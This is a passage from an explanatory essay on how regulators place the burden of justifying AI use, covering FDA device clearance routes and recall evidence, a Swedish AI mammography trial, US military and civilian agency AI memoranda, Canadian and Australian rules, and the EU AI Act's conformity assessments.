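| De Novo | General and special requirements give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Evidence about the new device | 264 days |
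| Premarket approval | There is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective | Clinical trial | 349 days |

The review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* and cover devices up to 2024. The difference in cost probably matters more. Rogers cites a survey of 204 mostly young companies, in which meeting the FDA's requirements cost $24 million on average for 510(k) clearance and $75 million for premarket approval.

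Suppose the maker of the hospital's ranking tool cites an older program that also sorts emergency patients. The maker has to show that the new tool does the same job at least as safely and as well, but nobody has to show that either program gets stroke patients to a doctor sooner than a nurse would.

### How far a chain of similar devices can drift

Once the FDA clears a device, another maker can use it as a predicate. Small differences can add up over successive clearances, which critics call "predicate creep". *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one chain that began with a kit for detecting illegal drugs, cleared in 1995. In 2005, the FDA cleared software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, with the drug kit as its predicate. In 2008, it cleared a test that works out where a cancer started, with the autoimmune software as its predicate. The link was that all three use a computer program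 to compare a sample with a database.

The chains can also be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

Meshes for repairing the pelvic floor show what can go wrong. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* traces them back to the ProteGen sling, whose own predicate was a hernia mesh that its developers had not tested in the pelvic floor. Surgeons adopted the new products very quickly, before full trial results existed. After many reports of serious complications, the FDA moved meshes for transvaginal repair into Class III in 2016, which required makers to provide evidence for their own products.

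Even a close match proves little if the predicate is flawed. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* cites an estimate that about 4.3% of devices rely on a predicate that has been recalled.

*FDA Deregulation Increases Safety and Innovation and Reduces Prices* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, makes the opposite complaint. It argues that makers often avoid the latest technology because a device that differs too much from older ones would fail the similarity test, so patients get devices that are less safe and more expensive than they need to be. Both complaints could be right, because comparing a new device with an old one can lead regulators to approve a bad device when the old one is poor, or to refuse a better device because it is too different. The De Novo route reduces the second problem, but its review takes longer.

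Devices with premarket approval also drift, because makers can change them through supplements to the original application. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 approved devices and found 10,766 supplements, or about 29 each. Devices with more supplements were more likely to be recalled. A strict first review therefore only partly addresses drift if later changes get a lighter review.

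### Why recall counts mislead

The best-known criticism of 510(k) clearance is Zuckerman and colleagues' *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (2011). They looked at 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious health problems or death. The FDA had cleared 80 of the devices (71%) through 510(k) and had given only 21 (19%) premarket approval. Another eight were exempt. They concluded that the system needed reform.

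However, the study did not account for how many devices went through each route. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA review process and recalls* reports that the FDA was reviewing only about 1% of devices through premarket approval. If so, roughly 1% of devices accounted for 19% of the most serious recalls, which makes the stricter route look worse.

Dubin and colleagues avoided this problem by following every device from its clearance or approval until its first recall or the end of 2019. Makers recalled 27% of the devices with premarket approval and 11% of those with 510(k) clearance. After allowing for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls.

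This doesn't mean that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous. A pacemaker is in Class III because a fault in it can kill. Makers of such devices also do more follow-up studies, which find more faults. The FDA's database lists a recall under the original approval even when the fault came from a change approved in a later supplement, so one "device" in the study may be dozens of versions.

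To judge the two routes, we would need to know how each device would have fared under the other one. The earlier study offers a small clue. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a systematic review, notes that 13 of the 80 cleared devices were in Class III and would normally have needed premarket approval. A trial might have exposed their faults earlier, but many device trials are too small to detect a rare malfunction. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that, in a newer group of 193 high-risk devices with premarket approval, 35% had faced a serious recall by July 2025.

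Recalls also depend on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it. Makers must normally report serious incidents to the FDA within 30 days, but BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes more than 400,000 reports that arrived over six months after the maker learned of the incident. If a regulator's records are poor, there could be few recalls even when many patients are injured. A useless device that injures nobody may never be recalled. Recall figures also leave out everyone who would have benefited from a device that never reached the market.

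### Devices that reached Europe first

Europe is a closer comparison, because many of the same devices went on sale there under a different rule. In the 2000s, private organisations called notified bodies certified high-risk devices for the European market. They checked that a device was safe and performed as intended but, unlike the FDA, did not require proof that it was effective for patients.

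Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, studied 309 new heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that Europe approved between 2005 and 2010. Of the 232 approved there first, 27% later had a safety alert or recall, compared with 14% of the 77 approved first in the United States. Adjusted for device type, company size and other factors, the rate was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. The 95% confidence interval is 1.4 to 6.2, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

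Companies chose where to launch, and they may have taken their less certain products to Europe. About 100 of the 232 devices had no American approval. Such choices make the study a weaker test of whether approval makes a given device safer, but they are consistent with a stricter rule keeping some of the worse devices out. The study also provides little evidence about 510(k) clearance. TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* reports that devices cleared that way reached the United States only a month after Europe, while those needing a new premarket approval took three years longer.

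*Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) considers both the benefits and the risks of access to coronary stents, the small tubes that hold open a narrowed heart artery, between 2004 and 2013. European doctors had 39 stents to choose from on average, while American doctors had 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. But only 20% of the stents sold solely in Europe had a published clinical trial, compared with 85% of those with FDA approval, and the American trials were much larger.

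Grennan and Town tested whether the extra trials taught doctors anything by looking at how European hospitals used stents that were then in American trials. Use of those stents rose and became steadier, as it would if doctors were learning that the stents worked. Use of other stents showed neither pattern. European doctors apparently learned almost nothing from ordinary use, probably because nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to its patients' outcomes.

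Grennan and Town then modeled how much testing would produce the greatest total benefit. They estimated that the best trials would be at least 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, a length statistically indistinguishable from American policy. More testing before sale could have raised the total benefit in Europe by 3–7%. Earlier access combined with monitoring after sale could have raised it by 15–18%, if the monitoring had been as informative as a trial and had cost nothing extra. That is an extreme case, but it suggests that better records would be worth more than a change in the length of trials.

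The result may not apply to other products. Both systems required evidence of safety, so the study can't show what would happen without it. The benefits are also inferred from doctors' choices. Stents are a large market with well-informed buyers. In the model, trials should be shorter when they cost more and longer when the existing products are good. By the same logic, a hospital whose nurses already sort patients well should ask for more evidence before it replaces their method.

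### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

Rogers compared device types that the FDA moved to a lighter class with similar types that stayed where they were. Twelve types moved from Class III to Class II, including a type of soft contact lens. Patents and new device submissions then rose by about 140% to more than 300%, depending on the comparison group. The new patents were also worth more, and other inventors cited them more often. The number of companies entering for the first time rose by 600%, from a starting rate of only one company per device type every ten years.

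Reports of serious injuries and deaths also rose after these moves, but the increase was not statistically significant. The study covered only twelve device types, so a real increase could easily go undetected. It gives good evidence that premarket approval held back innovation in these types, but much weaker evidence that relaxing it was safe.

Other types, such as ventilator tubing, moved from Class II to Class I and mostly stopped needing any review. Innovation increased less, and the rise in patents was not statistically significant in the comparison Rogers prefers. But prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, and serious incidents became less common. Rogers thinks safety improved partly because companies lost some legal protection that came with FDA clearance and so had more to fear from lawsuits. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which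 supports this explanation because they can't avoid paying damages by going bankrupt.

The FDA picked established device types with relatively good safety records, so the results show what happens when a regulator relaxes a rule after years of experience. Rogers also finds that moving a device type to lighter approval early, while people are still discovering how it fails, can increase the risk. The study therefore gives good reason to review strict rules regularly and drop those that people no longer learn much from, but little reason to start with a light rule for a new kind of AI.

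### AI devices and their predicates

The light rule has applied to most AI devices from the start. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Alshahrani, 2026) analysed the FDA's public list, which had 1,614 entries for decisions up to June 2026. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. New entries rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, and three quarters of all entries are for radiology. The list covers about 1,195 different devices because some appear several times, and the FDA warns that it is incomplete.

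One early decision can shape many later ones. In 2018, the FDA granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams when a scan suggests a blocked artery in the brain. By mid-2026, it had cleared 85 more entries in the category it created for that software. The FDA can set special requirements that later devices in the category have to meet, so this process isn't necessarily lax. But Alshahrani also cites research showing that many AI devices trace their predicates back to products with no AI in them, where the original review can't have considered how a trained model fails.

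There is little evidence on how cleared AI devices affect patients. IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 cleared devices, only 1.6% of which had reported data from a randomised trial. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) route lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices with FDA recall records. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation, meaning no test on patients or their past records, had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that reported it.

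Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the share for 510(k) devices in general. This is partly because many AI devices were new, and any recall of a device that has been on sale for only a year must be an early one. The study's other figures, which allow for this, suggest that 3.4% of devices are recalled in their first year and another 3.1% over the next two years. The risk seems to be highest at the start, but the 43% figure exaggerates the pattern.

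A later study makes the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But the gap was much smaller after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as whether the software came as part of a physical machine. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty was far larger than the difference. The adjustment included problems reported after sale, which may hide some of the benefit of testing. Clinical testing probably prevents some recalls, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how many.

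Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring tests on new patients before clearance or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker provides confirming data. The second idea resembles accelerated approval for drugs, except that the clearance would end by default, whereas the FDA had to spend years removing Makena from the market.

### Approving updates in advance

A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. This is awkward for AI developers, who often improve a model by retraining it on new data. The FDA can approve a range of future updates when it first authorises a device, under a predetermined change control plan. The agency published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

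In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses how the changes could affect safety and effectiveness. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker doesn't need to make another submission for updates that stay within it.

The maker of the hospital's tool might plan to retrain it twice a year on records from new hospitals. The maker could promise to release a new version only if it misses no more urgent patients than the old one, and to check this separately for children. A version that began to recommend treatments would fall outside the plan and need its own review.

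The maker still bears the burden of proof, but it now has to justify its method of updating rather than each update. That removes a reason to leave patients with an outdated model. The approach is risky because the FDA has to judge the tests before anyone knows what the retraining will do. If the tool's test cases come from 2026 and the patients of 2029 are different, every update could pass while the tool gets worse. A good plan would therefore also require checks on recent patients and a way to restore the previous version. IntuitionLabs reports that only 30 of the 295 AI devices in one count of 2025 clearances had a plan.

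### Software that needs no review

Some medical software is not legally a device at all. In 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed certain programs that support clinical decisions from the definition. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
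- It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

How many products escape review depends on how the FDA reads these conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the agency's 2022 guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it added restrictions that were not in the law. The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a new version of its guidance on wellness products the same day. According to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026), the two documents let more products go on sale without FDA review.

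FDA commissioner Martin Makary said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which was unusual for changes of this size. The next day, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports.

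The hospital's tool is a device if it reads heart traces. If it works only from the nurses' notes and shows its reasons, the maker might argue that it needs no review.

The fourth condition matters most here, because it relies on the professional to catch the software's mistakes. This is reasonable for a doctor with time to look up a drug interaction, but much less so for a nurse with thirty people waiting. People also tend to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly, which researchers call automation bias. A program can meet the legal condition by making its reasons available, even if hardly anyone reads them.

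AI advice can change what experts decide. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists examined 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. With AI support they raised far fewer false alarms, but they found 75% of the cancers, compared with 81% without it. They missed 39 cancers that they had previously found and detected only 16 new ones.

Even this result may not hold in a clinic. When radiologists first read the same images during ordinary screening, they found only 61% of the cancers and raised very few false alarms. Radiologists read differently when they know they are in a study and half the images show a tumour. To find out whether AI helps in real screening, somebody has to test it there.

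### What a randomised trial added

Swedish researchers did this in the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, an AI program called Transpara first rated each woman's risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate ratings, two read those with high ratings, and all could see the program's findings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that Transpara is authorised in the United States and Europe.

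The first safety analysis covered 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard screening. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The difference in detection rates was just short of statistical significance, so at that point the researchers could say only that detection had not got worse. In the interim results, AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%.

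Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, without producing more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, although that difference could be due to chance.

Clearance by similarity can show that a program reads mammograms about as well as an earlier one. The trial compared AI screening with the screening women would otherwise have received. Women were randomly assigned to one or the other, so healthier patients or better clinics are unlikely to explain the difference. It also tested the whole arrangement, including how radiologists responded to the program's advice and what happened when only one of them read most of the images.

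The follow-up also mattered because a program can find more cancers by detecting small ones that would never have caused harm, while still missing dangerous ones. Those missed cancers would tend to appear before the next screening, and the trial found no sign that cancers appearing between screenings had become more common. A test on stored images could not have shown this for the new way of working.

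The trial does not show that AI screening saves lives, which would take longer to establish. It also tested one program in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each image. In the United States usually only one does, so the saving in work would differ.

Another company could now seek clearance for a program by showing that it is similar to Transpara, without running a trial of its own. Requiring a trial with another 106,000 women for every new program would be excessive and would keep most small companies out. But the FDA could ask the company to test its program on the mammograms from the Swedish trial, where the outcomes are already known, and then to report the cancers that appear between screenings once clinics start using the program.

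## When must a public body justify using AI, and when must it justify refusing?

Drug and device laws put the burden of justification on companies that want to sell a product. Some of the rules governments make for their own staff now put it on officials who hold AI back.

A January 2026 strategy memorandum from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is meant to make the military an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). An office that refuses a data request from the department's chief digital and AI office must justify the refusal to the under secretary for research and engineering within seven days. The under secretary then resolves the matter or passes it to the deputy secretary.

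The memorandum sets no standard for an adequate justification and doesn't specify what happens to the data if the office misses the deadline. A weak justification probably won't be accepted for long, because the same under secretary is responsible for a monthly Barrier Removal Board that clears obstacles to AI and can waive any non-statutory requirement. The possible obstacles listed in the memorandum include testing, certification, contracting and the security authorisations software needs to run on military networks.

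The seven-day rule applies only to refusals to share data. A commander who would rather not use a particular AI tool doesn't have to file a reason. But the memorandum discourages that choice, because budget officials will review any exercise or experiment that makes no meaningful use of AI.

### Is slowness the greater risk?

The memorandum tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". It doesn't define alignment, which normally means how reliably an AI system does what people intend. It also calls for the latest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.

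The War Department's argument is about the harm of wrongly refusing useful AI. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez reports that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave a speech calling slow testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". If a useful tool spends a year in review, soldiers go without it for that time, and an enemy may already have something similar. Hegseth also complained that two decades of combat data sat in separate databases where nobody could use it.

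*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) criticises the strategy but accepts that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal. It also describes how much AI can speed up military work. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces used an AI model to help generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That figure measures speed but doesn't show how many of the targets were correct.

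Other critics object that the strategy turns oversight from the normal procedure into an exception that officials have to defend. Officials used to have to explain why they wanted to skip a test, but now they may have to justify keeping one to a board that exists to remove obstacles. The department has also been losing procurement staff, who would have to judge which safeguards it can safely drop. The criticism has limits, since the board cannot waive a statute, and the under secretary said in February that the military was still following its ethics principles, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026).

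The strategy's main weakness is that it applies one ranking of the two risks to every use. It covers chatbots for three million military and civilian staff as well as software that helps to plan and carry out attacks. Slowness may well be the greater risk for a tool that summarises documents, because someone can correct a bad summary, whereas a strike on the wrong building can't be undone. The earlier decision models would support different presumptions for these two uses, even if both relied on the same AI model.

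The 30-day target could also slow adoption. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators come to distrust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then work around it. They report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority projects. In May it had raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in its capacity to evaluate their models.

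### What the June memorandum changed

President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the military and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires rigorous testing and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for lawful use.

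Commentators disagree about how much the new national security memorandum on AI changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) argues that it decisively shifted the priority from governance to adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, points out that the memorandum has no equivalent to the Biden administration's lists of prohibited and high-impact uses or its minimum safeguards. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, are less alarmed in their separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as joint requirements. Horowitz finds more continuity than change but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out.

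Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum names no office to make sure AI is reliable. This seems a little unfair, because the memorandum gives the secretary of war and the intelligence chiefs 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But that put the deadline in early October, almost nine months after the department set its 30-day target for new models, so staff were supposed to deploy quickly before they had an agreed way to test.

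The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which many people took as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. An agency head can grant an exception to keep such a supplier for no more than a year, and must report it to the White House in writing within 30 days. The January strategy is much looser, setting no time limit or reporting duty for the Barrier Removal Board's waivers, including waivers of testing.

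### From cloud-first to AI-first

The idea that officials should choose a particular technology first predates the AI boom. *AI First* (2025), a proposal by the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) to the state of Victoria, traces it to the "cloud-first" policies of the 2010s. Cloud computing means renting computing power and storage over the internet instead of running your own machines. From about 2011, US agencies had to give priority to the cloud for new projects unless an alternative was shown to offer better value or security. Britain and Australia adopted their own versions in 2013.

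Victoria started with a milder rule, under which agencies would evaluate cloud services first for new and renewed systems. It later committed to investing in its own machines only when the cloud was unsuitable, so officials had to find a problem with the cloud before rejecting it, rather than just consider it first.

The association's proposal for AI is the milder kind. It would require agencies to "actively consider" AI when they plan projects and buy systems, and to begin with low-risk trials such as summarising documents. Press coverage described a stronger rule, in which agencies would have to justify not using AI. An agency that considered AI and decided against it would meet the association's requirement, but under the reported rule it would still have to defend its decision.

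The association calls Victoria's cloud policy a proven success, though it mostly cites strategies and guidelines rather than measured savings. The comparison with AI is also weaker than it looks, because moving a benefits system to the cloud changes where the program runs but shouldn't change who gets paid or how much. Adding AI to that system may change who gets paid, so a presumption that was reasonable for cloud could be reckless for AI.

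No government appears to have adopted a general duty to justify not using AI. The Department of War comes closest, with its seven-day rule and budget reviews, but neither covers every decision not to use AI.

A well-known example of the stronger rule comes from the private sector. In April 2025, Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that teams asking for more people or resources must first show why AI can't do the work. The presumption favours AI, and the team making the request bears the burden of justification. That burden is hard to meet because the team must prove that AI can't do something, and the tools change every few months. The rule doesn't require a team that uses AI badly to explain its choice.

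Shopify can reasonably accept that risk, since it bears most of the consequences of its own mistakes and can start hiring again. If a benefits agency copied the rule, many of the mistakes would harm claimants, who cannot switch to another agency.

### The American rules for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies in the United States work under a more balanced rule. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary obstacles to AI, but it puts the burden of justification on them when AI is "high-impact", meaning that its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The memorandum does not cover AI in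 national security systems.

The memorandum lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who qualifies for benefits, detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and controlling the movement of robots that could seriously injure someone. The list isn't exhaustive, so an agency has to apply the general definition to any other use.

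Suppose that the hospital with the ranking tool belongs to the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The list includes patient risk assessment, so the presumption applies if the ranking largely decides who sees a doctor first. Before using the tool, the department would have to test it under conditions like those in the emergency room and complete an impact assessment. The assessment would cover the following:

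- The tool's purpose and its expected benefit compared with what the nurses do now.
- The quality of the data behind it, and whether those data suit these patients.
- Its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, including the effects of not using AI.
- Its costs and any expected savings.
- Comments from a reviewer inside the department who did not help to develop it.
- The signature of the person who accepts the risk.

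The department could use a favourable study from another hospital as part of the assessment, but that study alone would not be enough to start using the tool. Once the tool was running, the department would have to monitor it, train the nurses, keep people in charge and, where appropriate, let patients ask for a human review. If the department couldn't do these things, it would have to stop using the tool.

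There are three other ways to go ahead, and they differ greatly in how much the department has to show.

| Route | What somebody must put in writing | Who decides | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet all the requirements | Test results and a full impact assessment | The official who accepts the risk | As long as the tool keeps meeting them |
| Find that the use is not high-impact | Why it does not fit the definition | An agency official, who notifies the agency's chief AI officer | Until the chief AI officer reopens the question |
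| Run a pilot | A certification that the pilot may go ahead | The chief AI officer | A limited period, on a limited scale |
| Waive a requirement | Why meeting it would increase overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations | The chief AI officer, who cannot delegate the decision | Until revoked, with a new certification every year |

The pilot route fits the earlier argument for learning from small, reversible trials. People who may deal with the AI should be able to opt out where possible, though this would be hard to arrange for patients who arrive unconscious.

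A waiver of the safeguards is the most demanding of the three options. The chief AI officer has to assess the risks of that system and report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. A finding that the use isn't high-impact needs only a written explanation, which the agency gives OMB on request. Agencies must normally publish summaries of both. An official who wants to avoid the safeguards therefore has a good reason to argue that the use isn't high-impact instead of asking for a waiver.

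### When is AI the "principal basis" for a decision?

The burden of justification depends largely on what counts as a decision made by a person rather than by AI. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies that several common uses of AI in recruitment are generally not high-impact. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, reports that these include helping to evaluate applicants. The office reasons that AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently checks the data and logic before adopting the AI's result.

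The office's chief information officer said that agencies had been "overly cautious" in assuming that any AI used in hiring was high-impact. Some agencies probably were, since an assistant that drafts job advertisements doesn't decide who gets a job, and a full impact assessment for it would waste time.

The advice is harder to defend for tools that assess and recommend applicants. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told Alder that such tools could strongly influence who gets hired without being subject to the safeguards. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The office says it relies on a real, independent review, which gives the decision its own justification. But a manager with 400 applications and a ranked list may read only the top 20. American device law makes a similar assumption about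 doctors and nurses who use decision software, and automation bias is a problem for both assumptions.

Canada avoids much of this argument. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that either assist or replace an official's judgment. A federal department must answer a questionnaire that rates the system's likely impact from Level I to Level IV, and the requirements become stricter as the level rises. The head of the department must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. At both levels, a person must make the final decision.

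In Canada, the most consequential systems need approval from someone outside the department that wants them, whereas an American agency can normally approve its own. The Canadian rule also has a weakness: the department fills in the questionnaire itself, and optimistic answers can produce a lower impact level.

Australia's policy for its federal agencies, updated on 15 December 2025, is somewhere between the two. It requires an impact assessment for certain uses, including those that materially influence administrative decisions, and more senior oversight where the risk is high. "Materially influence" should cover more tools than "principal basis". A program that recommends applicants to a manager would probably meet the Australian test, even if the manager reads every file. Agencies must also develop their own approach to adopting AI, but the policy does not require them to justify every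 decision not to use it.

### What happened at the 2026 deadline

American agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's safeguards to high-impact AI or stop using it. They had some time to prepare, because the Biden administration had introduced similar requirements in March 2024. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 agencies did.

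The rule changed some decisions. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 high-impact uses and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that didn't meet the requirements. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

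Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two general-purpose AI assistants, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records system. These changes may have been correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is seldom the main basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But they also released the agencies from the safeguards for high-impact systems, and an outsider can't easily tell from the inventory alone whether an agency was correcting a mistake or avoiding those safeguards.

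Waivers were very rare. FedScoop found one at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at the Los Alamos laboratory. The department had waived the independent review even though it listed the tool as not high-impact, which meant the tool needed no waiver. A low number of waivers is therefore poor evidence that agencies are meeting the requirements. The number of uses that agencies have declared not high-impact is more informative, and FedScoop reported in January that the Department of Homeland Security appeared to rely heavily on such declarations.

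The rules do not seem to have stopped agencies from adopting AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 3,611 reported uses, up from 1,757 the year before. Part of the increase probably comes from better reporting, and NASA alone added a great many, as an analyst told FedScoop. Most of the uses were still in pilots or earlier stages. But an agency that found the paperwork too burdensome would have had little reason to report so many.

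### Who reads the reasons?

Nobody seems to have measured how often having to write down a reason changes an agency's decision. The April deadline gives only rough evidence, because the agencies that retired an AI use might have done so anyway. In a better test, outside reviewers would assess a random sample of the uses that agencies found were not high-impact, without knowing what the agencies had decided.

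Outside reviewers have already found problems. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses in its inventory, and in September its inspector general told it to improve how it classifies them (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). Outside review can help even when an agency acts in good faith, because the people who want a tool are badly placed to notice that it needs more scrutiny.

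By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security published its updated inventory months after the April deadline, FedScoop reported. *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) concludes that the department has not met even the current administration's minimal transparency standards. In September the department adopted a new AI directive, which bans improper large-scale surveillance and improper predictions of people's future behaviour. However, *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including those bans.

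Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Wilkinson that such a waiver needs no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public and no expiry date. It must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so M-25-21's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of that memorandum's safeguards, but they may not apply when the officer lifts a ban that exists only in the department's own directive. The department could then face stricter conditions for skipping a test than for allowing a use it has prohibited.

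Other agencies have written narrower waiver powers. The National Archives, for example, allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a clear written determination, the National Law Review reports. Homeland Security could go further and make each waiver of a ban expire after a year unless its privacy and civil rights offices agreed to renew it.

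## Which laws require approval before AI is sold or used?

Few AI laws require approval before a system is sold or used, and public agencies mostly decide for themselves which AI to use. The European Union's AI Act has most companies assess their own high-risk systems, despite its reputation as an approval law. China comes much closer to requiring approval for chatbots and other AI services offered to the public. Montana does the opposite and requires its government to justify restrictions.

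### The AI Act's mixture of presumptions

The European Union's AI Act bans a short list of practices, such as building face-recognition databases by scraping photographs from the internet. A company can't escape a ban by showing that its product does more good than harm. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to also ban AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

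For ordinary image generators, the new bans work more like a safety requirement. A company may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such images, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them and lacks reasonable safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, those safeguards should "demonstrably" prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. The company therefore needs evidence that its safeguards work, but it doesn't have to show that evidence to any authority before selling the product.

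High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must first show that the systems meet requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. *Article 6* of the Act defines two groups of high-risk systems. One is AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift, or is itself a product such as a medical device, if EU law already requires an outside assessment of that product. The other is AI for listed uses in eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and migration. The list includes systems that sort emergency patients, so it covers the hospital's ranking tool.

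Most other AI can go on sale without an assessment. Makers of some systems must ensure that people are told they are dealing with a machine, or must mark the content the systems generate. Makers of general-purpose models have separate duties.

### Who checks a high-risk system?

The EU AI Act calls the check before sale a conformity assessment. Under Article 43, providers carry it out themselves in seven of the eight listed areas. In the eighth, biometrics, they may need a notified body to do it, the kind of organisation that also certifies medical devices in Europe.

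| High-risk system | Who assesses it | When the requirements start |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as ranking job applicants | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, if the standards don't exist or the provider hasn't fully applied them | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
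| AI in products such as lifts and medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
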